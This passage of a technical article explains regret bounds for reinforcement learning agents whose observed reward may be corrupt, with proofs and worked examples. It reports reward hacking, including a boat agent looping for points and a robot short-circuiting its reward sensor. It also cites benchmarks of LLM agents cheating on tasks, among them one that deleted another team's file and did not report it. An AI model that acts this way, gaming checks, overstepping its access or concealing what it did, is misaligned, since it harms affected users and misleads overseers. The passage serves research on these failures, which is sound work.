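# Regret bounds on true reward for reinforcement learning agents whose observed reward may be corrupt

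## True reward, observed reward and regret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more over time. The number is meant to represent what the designers want, but if a sensor fails or the scoring rule has a loophole, an agent can score very well without doing what they intended. The amount of intended reward that an agent fails to collect is called its regret. Regret can be bounded mathematically, and each bound rests on some assumption about how the number can go wrong.

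The usual setting for such results is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set $S$ of states the agent can be in and a finite set $A$ of actions. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind, a stationary policy, fixes one action for each state. A learning agent is a more general policy, since its next action may depend on everything it has seen so far.

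### When the score and the task come apart

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an experiment with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Their agent instead circled in a lagoon, timing each lap to hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

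In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) use the boat as one of their motivating examples, along with a hypothetical house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which from then on reads the maximum. The boat's designers specified the wrong reward, while the robot's may have specified the right one but used a faulty sensor. The agent faces the same situation in both cases, and the paper treats them as one problem. It also covers agents that seize control of their own reward channel and agents that systematically misinterpret what a human supervisor is doing.

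Agents built on large language models still do this. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan opened in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for the worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and describes one of the cases. An agent was asked to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A crude check that measured only free space would count this as a success.

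Telling agents how their work will be checked can be enough to prompt cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Regret measures how much the designers lose from such cheating, rather than how often it happens.

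### The corrupt reward MDP

To reason about that loss one needs both rewards in the same model. Everitt and colleagues put a dot over whatever is true and a hat over whatever the agent observes. Their corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, is a tuple

$$\mu = \langle S, A, \mathcal{R}, T, \dot R, C \rangle .$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, and $\dot R(s)$ is the true reward of state $s$, the one the designers intend. The new ingredient is the corruption function $C$. For each state it maps the true reward to the reward that the agent observes:

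$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)) .$$

In an ordinary state, $C_s$ is the identity, so the two rewards are equal. In the shower, $C_s$ sends every true reward to 1. A state is corrupt if its observed and true rewards differ. One could equally define the problem with two reward functions, $\dot R$ and $\hat R$, and no $C$, but the corruption function makes it easier to state assumptions about which states can be corrupt.

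The boat example is slightly harder to fit, because its true reward might depend on the finishing position or the time taken, which are facts about a whole race, while $\dot R$ depends only on the current state. This can be fixed by including more information in the state, such as how far the boat has come and how long it has been racing. The corruption function then raises the observed reward on the loop in the lagoon and leaves it unchanged on most of the rest of the course.

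The history of an agent in a CRMDP starts with the first state and the reward observed there, and each later step adds an action, the next state and the reward observed in that state. The history contains no dotted quantities. The agent knows that its environment belongs to a class $\mathcal{M}$ of CRMDPs, but not which member it is. The larger the class, the less the agent knows about its environment. Almost every assumption in this subject restricts $\mathcal{M}$.

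For simplicity, the definition assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, so a fault can affect the reward but not the agent's knowledge of its state. It also assumes that $C$ does not change over time. The paper leaves relaxing both assumptions to future work. The second is a real limitation, because an agent that tampers with its own sensor changes the corruption while it is acting.

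### Why corruption is harder than noise

Reinforcement learning has handled unreliable rewards from the start, provided that the unreliability is noise. Suppose a state has true reward 0.6, and each visit returns 0.6 plus a random error that is as likely to be high as low. The typical error in the average of $N$ readings shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so averaging a hundred readings gives a tenth of the error of a single one. Learning algorithms routinely average the rewards from each state and treat the average as more certain as visits accumulate.

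In the shower, the true reward is 0 but the robot's sensor reads 1 on every visit, so the average is also 1. More data only makes the robot more certain of the wrong number. If the sensor is also noisy, averaging removes the noise but not the fault. The observed reward is no longer an unbiased estimate of the true reward, so a method that relies on repetition cannot correct the error.

Noise affects all states alike, or at least independently of the agent's plans. Corruption poses a further difficulty because it can inflate the observed reward in only some states, and an agent that seeks high observed reward will go to those states. In the boat race, the faulty region was a small part of the map, but the agent spent its time there.

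### Regret in true reward

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by comparing the agent with the best that anyone could have done. Fix a start state $s_0$ and write

$$\dot G_t(\pi; \mu) = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \mathbb{E}\left[\dot R(s_k)\right]$$

for the true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect to collect up to time $t$ in environment $\mu$. The best policy for $\mu$ collects $\dot G^{*}_t(\mu) = \max_{\pi'} \dot G_t(\pi'; \mu)$, and the regret of $\pi$ is the amount by which it falls short of that:

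$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu, \pi, s_0, t) = \dot G^{*}_t(\mu) - \dot G_t(\pi; \mu) .$$

The maximum runs over all policies $\pi'$, including one tailored to $\mu$ with full knowledge of its transitions, true rewards and corruption. No learner starts with that knowledge, so some regret is unavoidable. An agent has to visit the shower, or find out about it in some other way, before it can decide whether to stay out. The benchmark also depends on how much true reward the environment offers. If every state has true reward 0, no agent has any regret. Low regret means that the agent collected nearly as much true reward as possible, which may still be very little.

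It also matters that the benchmark policy collects reward along its own path. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) contrasts this with an alternative definition that compares the learner with an optimal policy only in the states the learner visits. Under that alternative, if future rewards are discounted entirely, an agent that takes the best immediate reward has zero regret even if it never reaches the part of the environment with the good rewards.

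Since the agent does not know $\mu$, a guarantee has to cover the whole class. Worst-case regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t) = \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \mathrm{Reg}(\mu, \pi, s_0, t) .$$

This formula is demanding because the agent is fixed before an adversary picks the environment in which that agent does worst, while the benchmark policy is chosen afterwards, with knowledge of that environment.

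Regret is a total that usually grows with time, so it is convenient to divide it by the number of steps $t$. This gives the time-averaged regret, $\frac{1}{t}\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t)$. If rewards are between 0 and 1, its limit is too. Time-averaged regret tends to zero exactly when regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than $t$.

If regret grows like $\sqrt{t}$, the agent has lost 100 units of reward after ten thousand steps, or 0.01 per step, and 1,000 units after a million steps, or 0.001 per step. It never stops making mistakes, but they become rare. An agent whose time-averaged regret settles at 0.9 has lost about 900,000 units after a million steps, and it keeps losing reward at that rate because it has finished learning and settled on a bad policy. Most bounds for corrupt reward concern this second case, where time-averaged regret does not go to zero and the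 aim is to make its limit as small as possible.

The same measure is used for newer kinds of feedback. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies an agent that learns from comparisons, some of them corrupt, between courses of action, and it sums the agent's shortfall against an optimal policy under the true reward. It values policies more cautiously than an expectation would, by averaging over only the worst share of outcomes, but the dot and hat notation would apply in the same way.

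### Two agents, one score

What should an agent do with a reward signal that may be false? Everitt and colleagues define two idealised answers. Both agents are Bayesian: they start with a belief distribution $b$ that gives every environment $\mu$ in the class some positive probability, and they plan for a horizon of $t$ steps. The RL agent maximises expected observed reward,

$$\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_{b,t} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim b}\left[\hat G_t(\pi; \mu)\right] ,$$

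where $\hat G_t$ is the same sum as $\dot G_t$ with $\hat R$ in place of $\dot R$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim b}$ averages over the environments in the class, each weighted by its probability $b(\mu)$. The true-reward agent, which the paper calls the CR agent, maximises expected true reward:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{CR}}_{b,t} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim b}\left[\dot G_t(\pi; \mu)\right] .$$

The two formulas differ by one accent. If the horizon is long, both agents will typically explore first and then use what they have learned. For the RL agent, a reading of 1 in the shower is the goal itself. The true-reward agent treats the same reading as evidence about the true reward, which it cannot observe, and stays away from the shower if it believes a broken sensor is likely enough.

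Neither agent is practical to compute exactly, but tabular Q-learning converges to the RL agent's policy in simple settings. This standard algorithm keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state. Methods that infer a reward function from a human supervisor's behaviour are attempts to build something like the true-reward agent.

Regret is measured in true reward for both agents, whatever they maximise, so the RL agent gets no credit for its observed reward. In one version of the paper's gridworld experiment, a grid of 25 tiles had one goal tile with true reward 0.9 and one corrupt tile with observed reward 1 and true reward 0; the other tiles gave 0.1. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, Q-learning averaged 0.923 in observed reward and 0.009 in true reward. A policy chosen with knowledge of the grid goes to the goal tile and stays there, averaging almost 0.9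 per step, so the time-averaged regret of Q-learning is about 0.89. Judged by observed reward alone, Q-learning would rank above that policy.

### A worked example with two states

The house robot can be in one of two places, a kitchen or a shower. It can stay where it is or move to the other place, and moves always succeed. The observed reward is 0.9 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. In the first environment, $\mu_1$, the kitchen's observed reward is correct, but the shower's is corrupt, and the true reward there is 0.

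The robot starts in the kitchen, and the best informed policy stays there and collects 0.9 per step. In this example, the robot's long-run average regret depends almost entirely on where it settles. If it tries the shower once and then returns to the kitchen for good, its regret stays at 0.9 and its time-averaged regret tends to zero. If it goes to the shower and stays, it loses 0.9 at every step, so its regret after $t$ steps is $0.9t$ and its time-averaged regret stays at 0.9. If it tosses a fair coin once to decide where to settle, its expected time-averaged regret is 0.45.

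However, the robot cannot know that it is in $\mu_1$, because the same two readings are also consistent with $\mu_2$ and $\mu_3$. In $\mu_2$, nothing is corrupt and the shower's true reward is 1. In $\mu_3$, the shower is not corrupt but the kitchen is, and the kitchen's true reward is 0.

| Environment | True reward, kitchen | True reward, shower | Regret if it settles in the kitchen | Regret if it settles in the shower | Regret if it tosses a coin |
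|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_1$: shower corrupt | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| $\mu_2$: nothing corrupt | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| $\mu_3$: kitchen corrupt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Worst case | | | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

All regrets in the table are long-run time averages. The coin has the lowest worst-case regret, even though in each environment some fixed choice does better. Its worst-case regret of 0.5 is still poor, about half of the worst possible, and a later theorem shows that no agent can do much better than that without assumptions on the corruption. If the designers can rule out $\mu_3$, say because they have checked the kitchen sensor, then settling in the kitchen has a worst-case regret of 0.1.

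In this example, the Bayesian RL agent settles in the shower in all three environments, since the observed reward there is 1, compared with 0.9 in the kitchen. The Bayesian true-reward agent's choice depends on its beliefs. If it gives $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $\mu_3$ probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the expected true reward is $0.9 \times (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.81$ in the kitchen and $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$ in the shower, so it settles in the kitchen. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the kitchen's expected true reward is still 0.81 but the shower's is 0.9, so it settles in the shower. The three environments produce identical observations, so nothing the agent observes can change the choice it makes from its initial beliefs. This weakness is behind the later result that both agents can fail almost completely with only a few corrupt states.

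### The reference point without corruption

To judge how much corruption harms a learner, one needs to know what the learner can achieve without it. The usual reference is UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues. It estimates the mean reward and transition probabilities of each state-action pair and builds confidence regions around these estimates. Among the MDPs within these regions, UCRL2 picks the one with the highest achievable average reward and follows a near-optimal policy for it. If that reward is achievable in the true MDP, the algorithm collects it. Otherwise, it gathers data that correct the estimates. It computes a new policy once it has visited some state-action pair as often under the current policy as in all earlier steps combined.

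In the form that Everitt and colleagues use, the regret of UCRL2 after $t$ steps is at most

$$c \cdot D \cdot |S| \cdot \sqrt{t\,|A| \log t} ,$$

with probability at least $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$. The numbers of states and actions are $|S|$ and $|A|$, and the logarithm is the natural one. The constant $c$ is $34\sqrt{3/2}$, or about 42. It comes from the original theorem, which bounds regret by $34\,D|S|\sqrt{|A|\,t\log(t/\delta)}$ with probability $1-\delta$ for any chosen $\delta$. Setting $\delta = 1/\sqrt{t}$ turns the logarithm into $\frac{3}{2}\log t$. When the guarantee fails, the agent loses at most 1 per step, or $t$ in all, and since that happens with probability at most $1/\sqrt{t}$ it adds no more than $\sqrt{t}$ to the expected regret.

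The diameter $D$ of an environment is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each pair. In the kitchen and shower example it is 1. If each attempt to move failed half of the time, it would be 2. If the shower door locked behind the robot forever, it would be infinite and the bound would be vacuous, as it should be. A learner has to explore, and a bad action may put it in a poor region that takes up to $D$ steps to leave. If it could never leave, it would lose a constant amount of reward at every later step because of one exploratory mistake. An MDP with finite diameter is called communicating.

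The bound grows with $t$ as $\sqrt{t \log t}$, which tends to zero when divided by $t$, so the time-averaged regret vanishes whatever the values of the other quantities. The constants are large, however. With two states, two actions and $D = 1$, the bound on time-averaged regret exceeds the largest regret possible for the first ten thousand steps. It falls to about 0.44 after a million steps and about 0.05 after a hundred million.

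Jaksch and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can have worst-case regret below $0.015\sqrt{D|S||A|t}$ when the environment is large enough and the run long enough. UCRL2's guarantee is larger than this lower bound by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{D|S|}$. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) closed this gap up to logarithmic factors with a variant of UCRL2 that uses the variance of the data to set its confidence intervals. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) gave the first algorithm for this setting that attains the best worst-case rate and also has a bound that adapts to how random the environment is.

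All of these guarantees assume that the rewards an algorithm observes are the true rewards. When UCRL2 learns from the observed rewards in $\mu_1$, its regret bound still holds, but only for observed reward. Each step in the kitchen adds 0.1 to observed regret, so the number of steps it spends there is at most ten times its observed regret, which is a vanishing fraction of all steps. It spends the rest in the shower, where the true loss is 0.9 per step. An algorithm with lower observed regret would settle in the shower sooner.

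## Why no agent has a guarantee if any corruption is possible

The robot with a kitchen and a shower could not tell which of its readings was false, and the best worst-case regret it could hope for was about half of the largest regret possible. Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a No Free Lunch theorem. Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 (say 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on), and the class $\mathcal{M}$ contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for every policy $\pi$, start state $s_0$ and time $t$,

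$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\check\pi} \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check\pi, s_0, t) .$$

The maximum on the right is the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy, which may be one designed to do as badly as it can. No agent can reduce its own worst-case regret below half of that value. Since the inequality holds for every $t$, running the agent longer does not remove this limit.

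### The mirror-image proof

Take any environment $\mu$ with true reward $\dot R$ and corruption function $C$. Its mirror image $\mu^-$ has the same states, actions and transitions, but

$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x) .$$

A state worth 0.9 in $\mu$ is worth 0.1 in $\mu^-$. Even spacing ensures that $1 - r$ is a possible reward whenever $r$ is, and the class contains all functions, so it contains $\mu^-$ as well. The observed reward in the mirror image is

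$$C^-_s(\dot R^-(s)) = C_s\bigl(1 - (1 - \dot R(s))\bigr) = C_s(\dot R(s)) = \hat R(s) .$$

The two reversals cancel, and the agent observes the same rewards in both environments.

An agent chooses its actions from the states, actions and observed rewards in its history. Every such history is equally likely in $\mu$ and in $\mu^-$, so the agent visits each state equally often in both. On each visit its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1, and it collects $t+1$ rewards from time 0 to time $t$. Therefore

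$$\dot G_t(\pi; \mu) + \dot G_t(\pi; \mu^-) = t + 1 .$$

Whatever the agent gains in one environment, it loses in the other.

To get from returns to regret, let $M_\mu$ be the most true reward that any policy can expect in $\mu$, and $m_\mu$ the least. The best policy for the mirror image is the one that collects least in $\mu$, so $M_{\mu^-} = t + 1 - m_\mu$. Adding the agent's regrets in the two environments gives

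$$M_\mu + M_{\mu^-} - (t + 1) = M_\mu - m_\mu .$$

The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so the agent's regret is at least $\frac{1}{2}(M_\mu - m_\mu)$ in one of the two environments. The largest regret that any policy can have in $\mu$ is $M_\mu - m_\mu$. If we choose $\mu$ to maximize this difference, it equals the worst-case regret of the worst policy, which proves the theorem.

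The argument uses only one environment and its mirror image, so it works for any class that includes the mirror image of its widest-gap environment, even if the class doesn't contain every function. The bound is relative to that gap. If the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes, the gap is zero and no policy has any regret.

### From two states to many

Let the corruption functions fix the observed rewards at 0.9 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, whatever the true rewards are. In one environment, the true reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower, and in the other these values are swapped. Suppose an agent spends an expected share $p$ of its time in the kitchen. Apart from any regret from the first move, its average regret is $1 - p$ in the first environment and $p$ in the second. The larger of the two is at least 1/2, and equals 1/2 only if the agent divides its time evenly.

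So with two states the factor of one half is exact. With more states it is loose. Suppose there are $n$ states, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, and it can stay wherever it likes. Fix all the readings again, so that they do not depend on the true rewards. The agent's expected shares of time in the $n$ states add up to 1, so there is some state where it spends at most $1/n$ of its time. Put a true reward of 1 on that state and 0 on all the others. A policy that knows this goes there and collects 1 per step, while the agent averages at most $1/n$. Its long-run average regret is at least

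$$1 - \frac{1}{n} .$$

With 25 states, as many as there were tiles in the gridworld experiment, this is 0.96. The theorem alone gives 0.5.

An agent that divides its time evenly among the states has regret of at most $1 - 1/n$, because it collects the mean of the true rewards, which is at least $1/n$ of the best state's reward. So this agent, which ignores every reading, has the lowest worst-case regret possible in this setting. This supports a remark in the conclusion of the 2017 paper that, without assumptions on the corruption, no agent can outperform a random one. The bound with a factor of one half is too weak to support that remark, because it allows an agent to have half the regret of a random one.

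But "random" has to mean spending equal time in each state. If 99 of 100 actions lead to the shower, a robot that picks its actions at random spends 99% of its time there. Its worst-case regret is 0.99, although 0.5 was achievable.

### Worst cases and averages

The theorem takes its name from *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997), which proved that any two search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, even if one of them searches at random. In that setting, an algorithm receives the correct value of every point it tries, whereas an agent with corrupt rewards may never learn the true values of the states it visits. Wolpert and Macready also average over problems, while Everitt's theorem concerns the worst one.

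An averaged version does hold for corrupt rewards, though under a strange prior. The prior gives equal weight to every combination of a true reward function and a corruption function, so every possible observed reward is equally likely whatever a state's true reward. Observed rewards therefore carry no information about true rewards, every state has an expected true reward of 1/2, and every agent averages 1/2 per step. The prior is strange because, with eleven possible rewards, it implies that an observed reward is correct only one time in eleven, and hardly anyone would install a sensor they believed to be that unreliable.

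Under a more sensible prior, agents differ in their expected true reward. Suppose a state with an observed reward of 1 has a true reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. An agent that settles in such a state has an expected average true reward of 0.9, which may be acceptable, although its worst-case regret is still 1. The theorem does not apply to expected reward.

Still, designers should be careful about where they get such a number. If 1% of states are worth 1 and, independently, 1% of sensors are stuck at 1, then 99% of sensors work, but only about half of the states where the sensor reads 1 are actually worth 1. A reward-seeking agent goes to states with that reading.

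*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether a preference for simple hypotheses could supply the missing prior in a related problem, inverse reinforcement learning, where an agent infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. Someone who always picks tea over coffee may like tea and choose well, or like coffee and reliably choose badly. In general, reversing both the reward function and the "planner", the rule that turns rewards into behaviour, leaves the behaviour unchanged. This is the mirror image again, and the same half-of-maximum bound on regret follows.

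Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a simplicity prior, the usual way around No Free Lunch results, fails here. A program that describes the reversed pair is about as short as one that describes the original. Some degenerate explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed policy anyway, are among the shortest. The argument is only semi-formal because it depends on measuring program length in a "reasonable" language, which has no agreed definition.

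When rewards may be corrupt, a simplicity prior favours trusting the observed reward. "Every reading is correct" is simpler than "every reading is reversed", so the prior would break the tie between them. But "every reading is correct" is also simpler than "every reading is correct except in the shower", so the same prior pushes the robot towards the shower whether or not the sensor there works.

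### Breaking the tie

Information or an assumption that rules out the mirror image does help. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, built a small game around this. Exactly one of two buttons gives a point, and a scorekeeper reports each result. After four accurate rounds, the reports flip. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started reporting the opposite of every result, and both cases produce exactly the same history.

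Nik Khah gave such histories to language models and asked whether the scorekeeper was accurate. Given no other information, Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, answered "lying" every time the reports had flipped and 19% of the time when they had not. But whether the reports flip is not evidence of whether the scorekeeper is lying, since a scorekeeper who starts lying just as the buttons swap produces reports that do not flip.

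One independently verified result is enough to tell whether the scorekeeper is lying, because under the game's rules a scorekeeper who starts lying never stops. Given that result, the model identified every lying scorekeeper, but it also wrongly accused an honest one 38% of the time when nothing had changed and 58% of the time when the buttons had swapped. The model had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so these error rates are weak evidence of how current systems would perform with time to think. They do show that an agent can have decisive evidence and still misuse it. The evidence also has to be trustworthy. Everitt and colleagues note that their impossibility result also holds for agents that receive reports about other states, if all of those reports may be corrupt in a consistent way.

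Sometimes an assumption about the form of the corruption is enough, without extra data. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the true rewards of two states differ by no more than the distance between them, given a suitable measure of distance. They also assume that each corrupt state violates this rule against the honest states more than any honest state violates it against all states together. Their algorithm ranks the states by how badly they violate the rule and marks them as corrupt in that order, stopping when the next state does not violate it against any other unmarked state.

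The function $1 - \dot R$ is exactly as smooth as $\dot R$, so smoothness alone would not exclude the mirror image. The second assumption does, because if most states are non-corrupt in $\mu$, most are corrupt in $\mu^-$, and these corrupt states agree with their neighbours instead of differing from them.

Mancuso and colleagues tried this on a five-by-five grid where true reward falls from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges, and two corners with a true reward of 6 have an observed reward of 11. A standard learning algorithm trained on the observed rewards averaged 48 in true reward. With corruption detection it reached 64, the same as when it trained on the true rewards, but it needed 57,000 episodes instead of about 31,000. Their guarantee of zero regret requires an optimal policy that never enters a corrupt state, but the method also reached 64 on a second grid where the best route runs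 through corrupt tiles, at roughly double the number of episodes. These are toy environments with a distance measure chosen to suit them, and finding a suitable measure for a realistic task may take most of the effort.

### Why not just assume that errors are small?

Perhaps the most natural restriction is that observed and true reward never differ by more than some small $\varepsilon$:

$$|\hat R(s) - \dot R(s)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s .$$

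The problem would be easy if every policy's average observed reward were within $\varepsilon$ of its average true reward. The policy with the highest observed reward could look up to $\varepsilon$ better than it is, and another policy could look up to $\varepsilon$ worse, so the average regret after learning would be at most $2\varepsilon$, or 0.1 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. An ordinary algorithm such as UCRL2 would achieve this in the long run.

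With many states, $2\varepsilon$ is also close to the best possible guarantee. Every state might have an observed reward of 0.5, while one has a true reward of $0.5 + \varepsilon$ and the others $0.5 - \varepsilon$. If the good state is the one the agent visits least, as before, the average regret is at least $2\varepsilon(1 - 1/n)$.

Everitt and colleagues nevertheless reject the restriction, because all of their motivating examples violate it. In the shower example, the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be 1. The resulting bound of 2 is useless because regret cannot exceed 1 per step. The boat race and the hijacked reward channel violate the restriction in the same way.

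A small $\varepsilon$ describes a slightly miscalibrated sensor well, but it rules out the failures that the theory is meant to address, in which the error is large but may be confined to a few states. The 2017 paper therefore limits the number of corrupt states and allows the error in each to be arbitrarily large.

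## Why few corrupt states can still ruin agents that maximise reward

A limit on the number of corrupt states rules out the mirror-image argument, because most states in the mirror image would be corrupt. But Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that knows the limit can still do badly. They add several assumptions that make the agent's task easier, and still find classes of environments in which both of their Bayesian agents, the RL agent and the true-reward agent, have the largest possible regret.

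### What the agent may assume

The first assumption is limited reward corruption (Assumption 12 in the paper). It divides the states into a safe set $S^{\text{safe}}$ and a risky set $S^{\text{risky}}$, and it has two parts that hold in every environment of the class:

1. No safe state is corrupt.
2. At most $q$ of the risky states are corrupt.

In the paper's example of a safe state, the agent is back in the lab, where the designers have made virtually certain that its reward signal works. The agent knows $q$ and which states are safe, but it doesn't know which risky states are corrupt. If $q = 0$, there is no corruption, and if no state is safe and $q$ equals the number of states, the assumption places no limit on which states can be corrupt.

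The second assumption is that the environment is easy (Assumption 14), which has three parts:

1. The environment is communicating, so no mistake can trap the agent.
2. Every state has an action that keeps the agent in that state.
3. For every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a share $\delta$ of the risky states has true reward below $\delta$:

$$\left|\{s \in S^{\text{risky}} : \dot R(s) < \delta\}\right| \le \delta\,|S^{\text{risky}}| .$$

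By the third part, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more, and at least a third have 2/3 or more. If there are $n$ risky states, the lowest true reward must be at least $1/n$, the second lowest at least $2/n$, and so on up to the highest, which must be 1. The lowest true rewards that ten risky states can have are therefore 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which average 0.55.

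Everitt and colleagues say that agents usually can't stay in one state and keep collecting reward, except in toy problems and bandits (problems where an agent repeatedly picks from a fixed menu of options). They assume agents can do this because it simplifies the theory and makes a negative result stronger. They are more hopeful about the third part of the assumption, which limits how many states can have low true reward. Rewards in practice are often sparse, but there are usually many ways to get them, so a weaker version may hold in many practical situations. The exact version is demanding, though. The 25-tile gridworld from the first experiment violates it badly, since 24 of its tiles have a true reward of 0.1 or less and the assumption allows at most 12 below 0.5.

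The third part requires at least half of the risky states to have a true reward of 1/2 or more, in order to exclude needle-in-a-haystack problems. For example, suppose the observed reward is 0 everywhere and is correct in all states but one, where the true reward is 1. Only that state is corrupt, yet any agent could settle there only by luck, so this environment doesn't help to compare agents.

The third part leaves out the safe states on purpose. If the agent could find a safe state with a true reward of 0.8, it could stay there and never have a time-averaged regret above 0.2, whatever happened elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues thought this would make the problem too easy.

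### Two wrong readings out of ten

Under these assumptions, the theorem (Theorem 16 in the paper) is as follows. For any number $n$ of risky states and any $q$ from 2 to $n$, there is a class $\mathcal{M}$ that satisfies both assumptions and in which

$$\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t)}{t} \;\to\; 1 - \frac{1}{n} \quad \text{as } t \to \infty ,$$

whether $\pi$ is the RL agent or the true-reward agent. The result for the true-reward agent also needs a mild condition on its prior $b$. In the conference version, Everitt and colleagues print the number of all states in place of $n$, but the proof gives the number of risky states. The two agree if no state is safe.

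With $n = 10$, there are ten risky states and ten actions. Action $k$ takes the agent to state $k$ from anywhere, so the agent can reach any risky state in one step and stay there by repeating the action. The possible rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. At most two states are corrupt. Any safe states have a true reward of only 0.1, so the agent would earn little by staying in them.

Suppose the agent has tried every state, and the observed reward was 0.1 in state 1, 0.2 in state 2, and so on up to 1 in state 10. These are two of the possible explanations:

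| | State 1 | States 2 to 9 | State 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1 |
| True reward if nothing is corrupt | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1 |
| True reward if states 1 and 10 are corrupt | 1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.1 |

The RL agent settles in state 10. If nothing is corrupt, that is the best state, and the agent's time-averaged regret goes to zero. If states 1 and 10 are corrupt, the agent collects a true reward of 0.1 per step, while a policy that knows the environment goes to state 1 and collects 1, so the agent's time-averaged regret is 0.9. No agent can do worse in this class, because no state has a true reward below 0.1.

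The agent can't use the assumptions to rule out the second explanation. Both explanations have the same ten true rewards, and only their order differs. The third part of the easy-environment assumption depends only on how many states have high true reward, so swapping the rewards of two states doesn't affect it.

The swap needs two corrupt states. If state 10 were the only corrupt one and had a true reward of 0.1, then two states would have a true reward of 0.1 and none would have 1. For $\delta = 0.15$, the assumption allows only one state with a true reward below $\delta$, so this environment isn't in the class. An agent that knew $q = 1$ could therefore conclude that the observed reward of 1 in state 10 was correct. With $q = 2$, the agent can't rule out the swap, because state 1 can have a true reward of 1 and an observed reward of 0.1.

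The theorem's construction requires $q > 1$ because it uses one sensor that reads too high and another that reads too low, but a single corrupt state can do as much damage in a slightly different class of environments. As in the boat race and the shower, the only fault is then a reading that is too high. Let the readings be 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9, and then 1 in two states, one of which may be corrupt with a true reward of 0.1. This gives the same ten true rewards as before with only one corrupt state. If the RL agent always breaks the tie in the same way, its regret is 0.9 in the environment where it picks the corrupt state.

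Adding uncorrupted states doesn't help either. With a thousand risky states, two corrupt ones make up 0.2% of the total, yet both agents have a worst-case regret of 0.999. Each agent ends up in one state, so its regret depends on whether that state is corrupt, which the share of corrupt states doesn't determine.

### Why it doesn't help to treat reward as evidence

The RL agent unsurprisingly fails, since it maximises readings and the readings it gets are high. The true-reward agent would avoid state 10 if it believed the sensor there was probably broken, but it would still have to choose another state. After it has visited every state, one state, $s^*$, will typically have the highest expected true reward given its prior and the readings.

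The proof shows that for any choice of $s^*$, the class contains an environment with the same readings in which $s^*$ has a true reward of 0.1 and some other state has a true reward of 1. If $s^*$ is state 1, this is the environment with no corruption. If $s^*$ is state 7, for example, its true reward is 0.1, state 1's is 1, and the other eight states' true rewards match their readings. Only two states are corrupt, and enough states still have high rewards to satisfy the assumption. Since the readings are the same, the agent makes the same choice as before, and its regret is 0.9.

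Bayes' rule shows why more data can't rescue it. Let $h$ be the agent's history, and let $\mu$ and $\mu'$ be two environments that differ only in their true rewards and corruption and produce the same readings. Then

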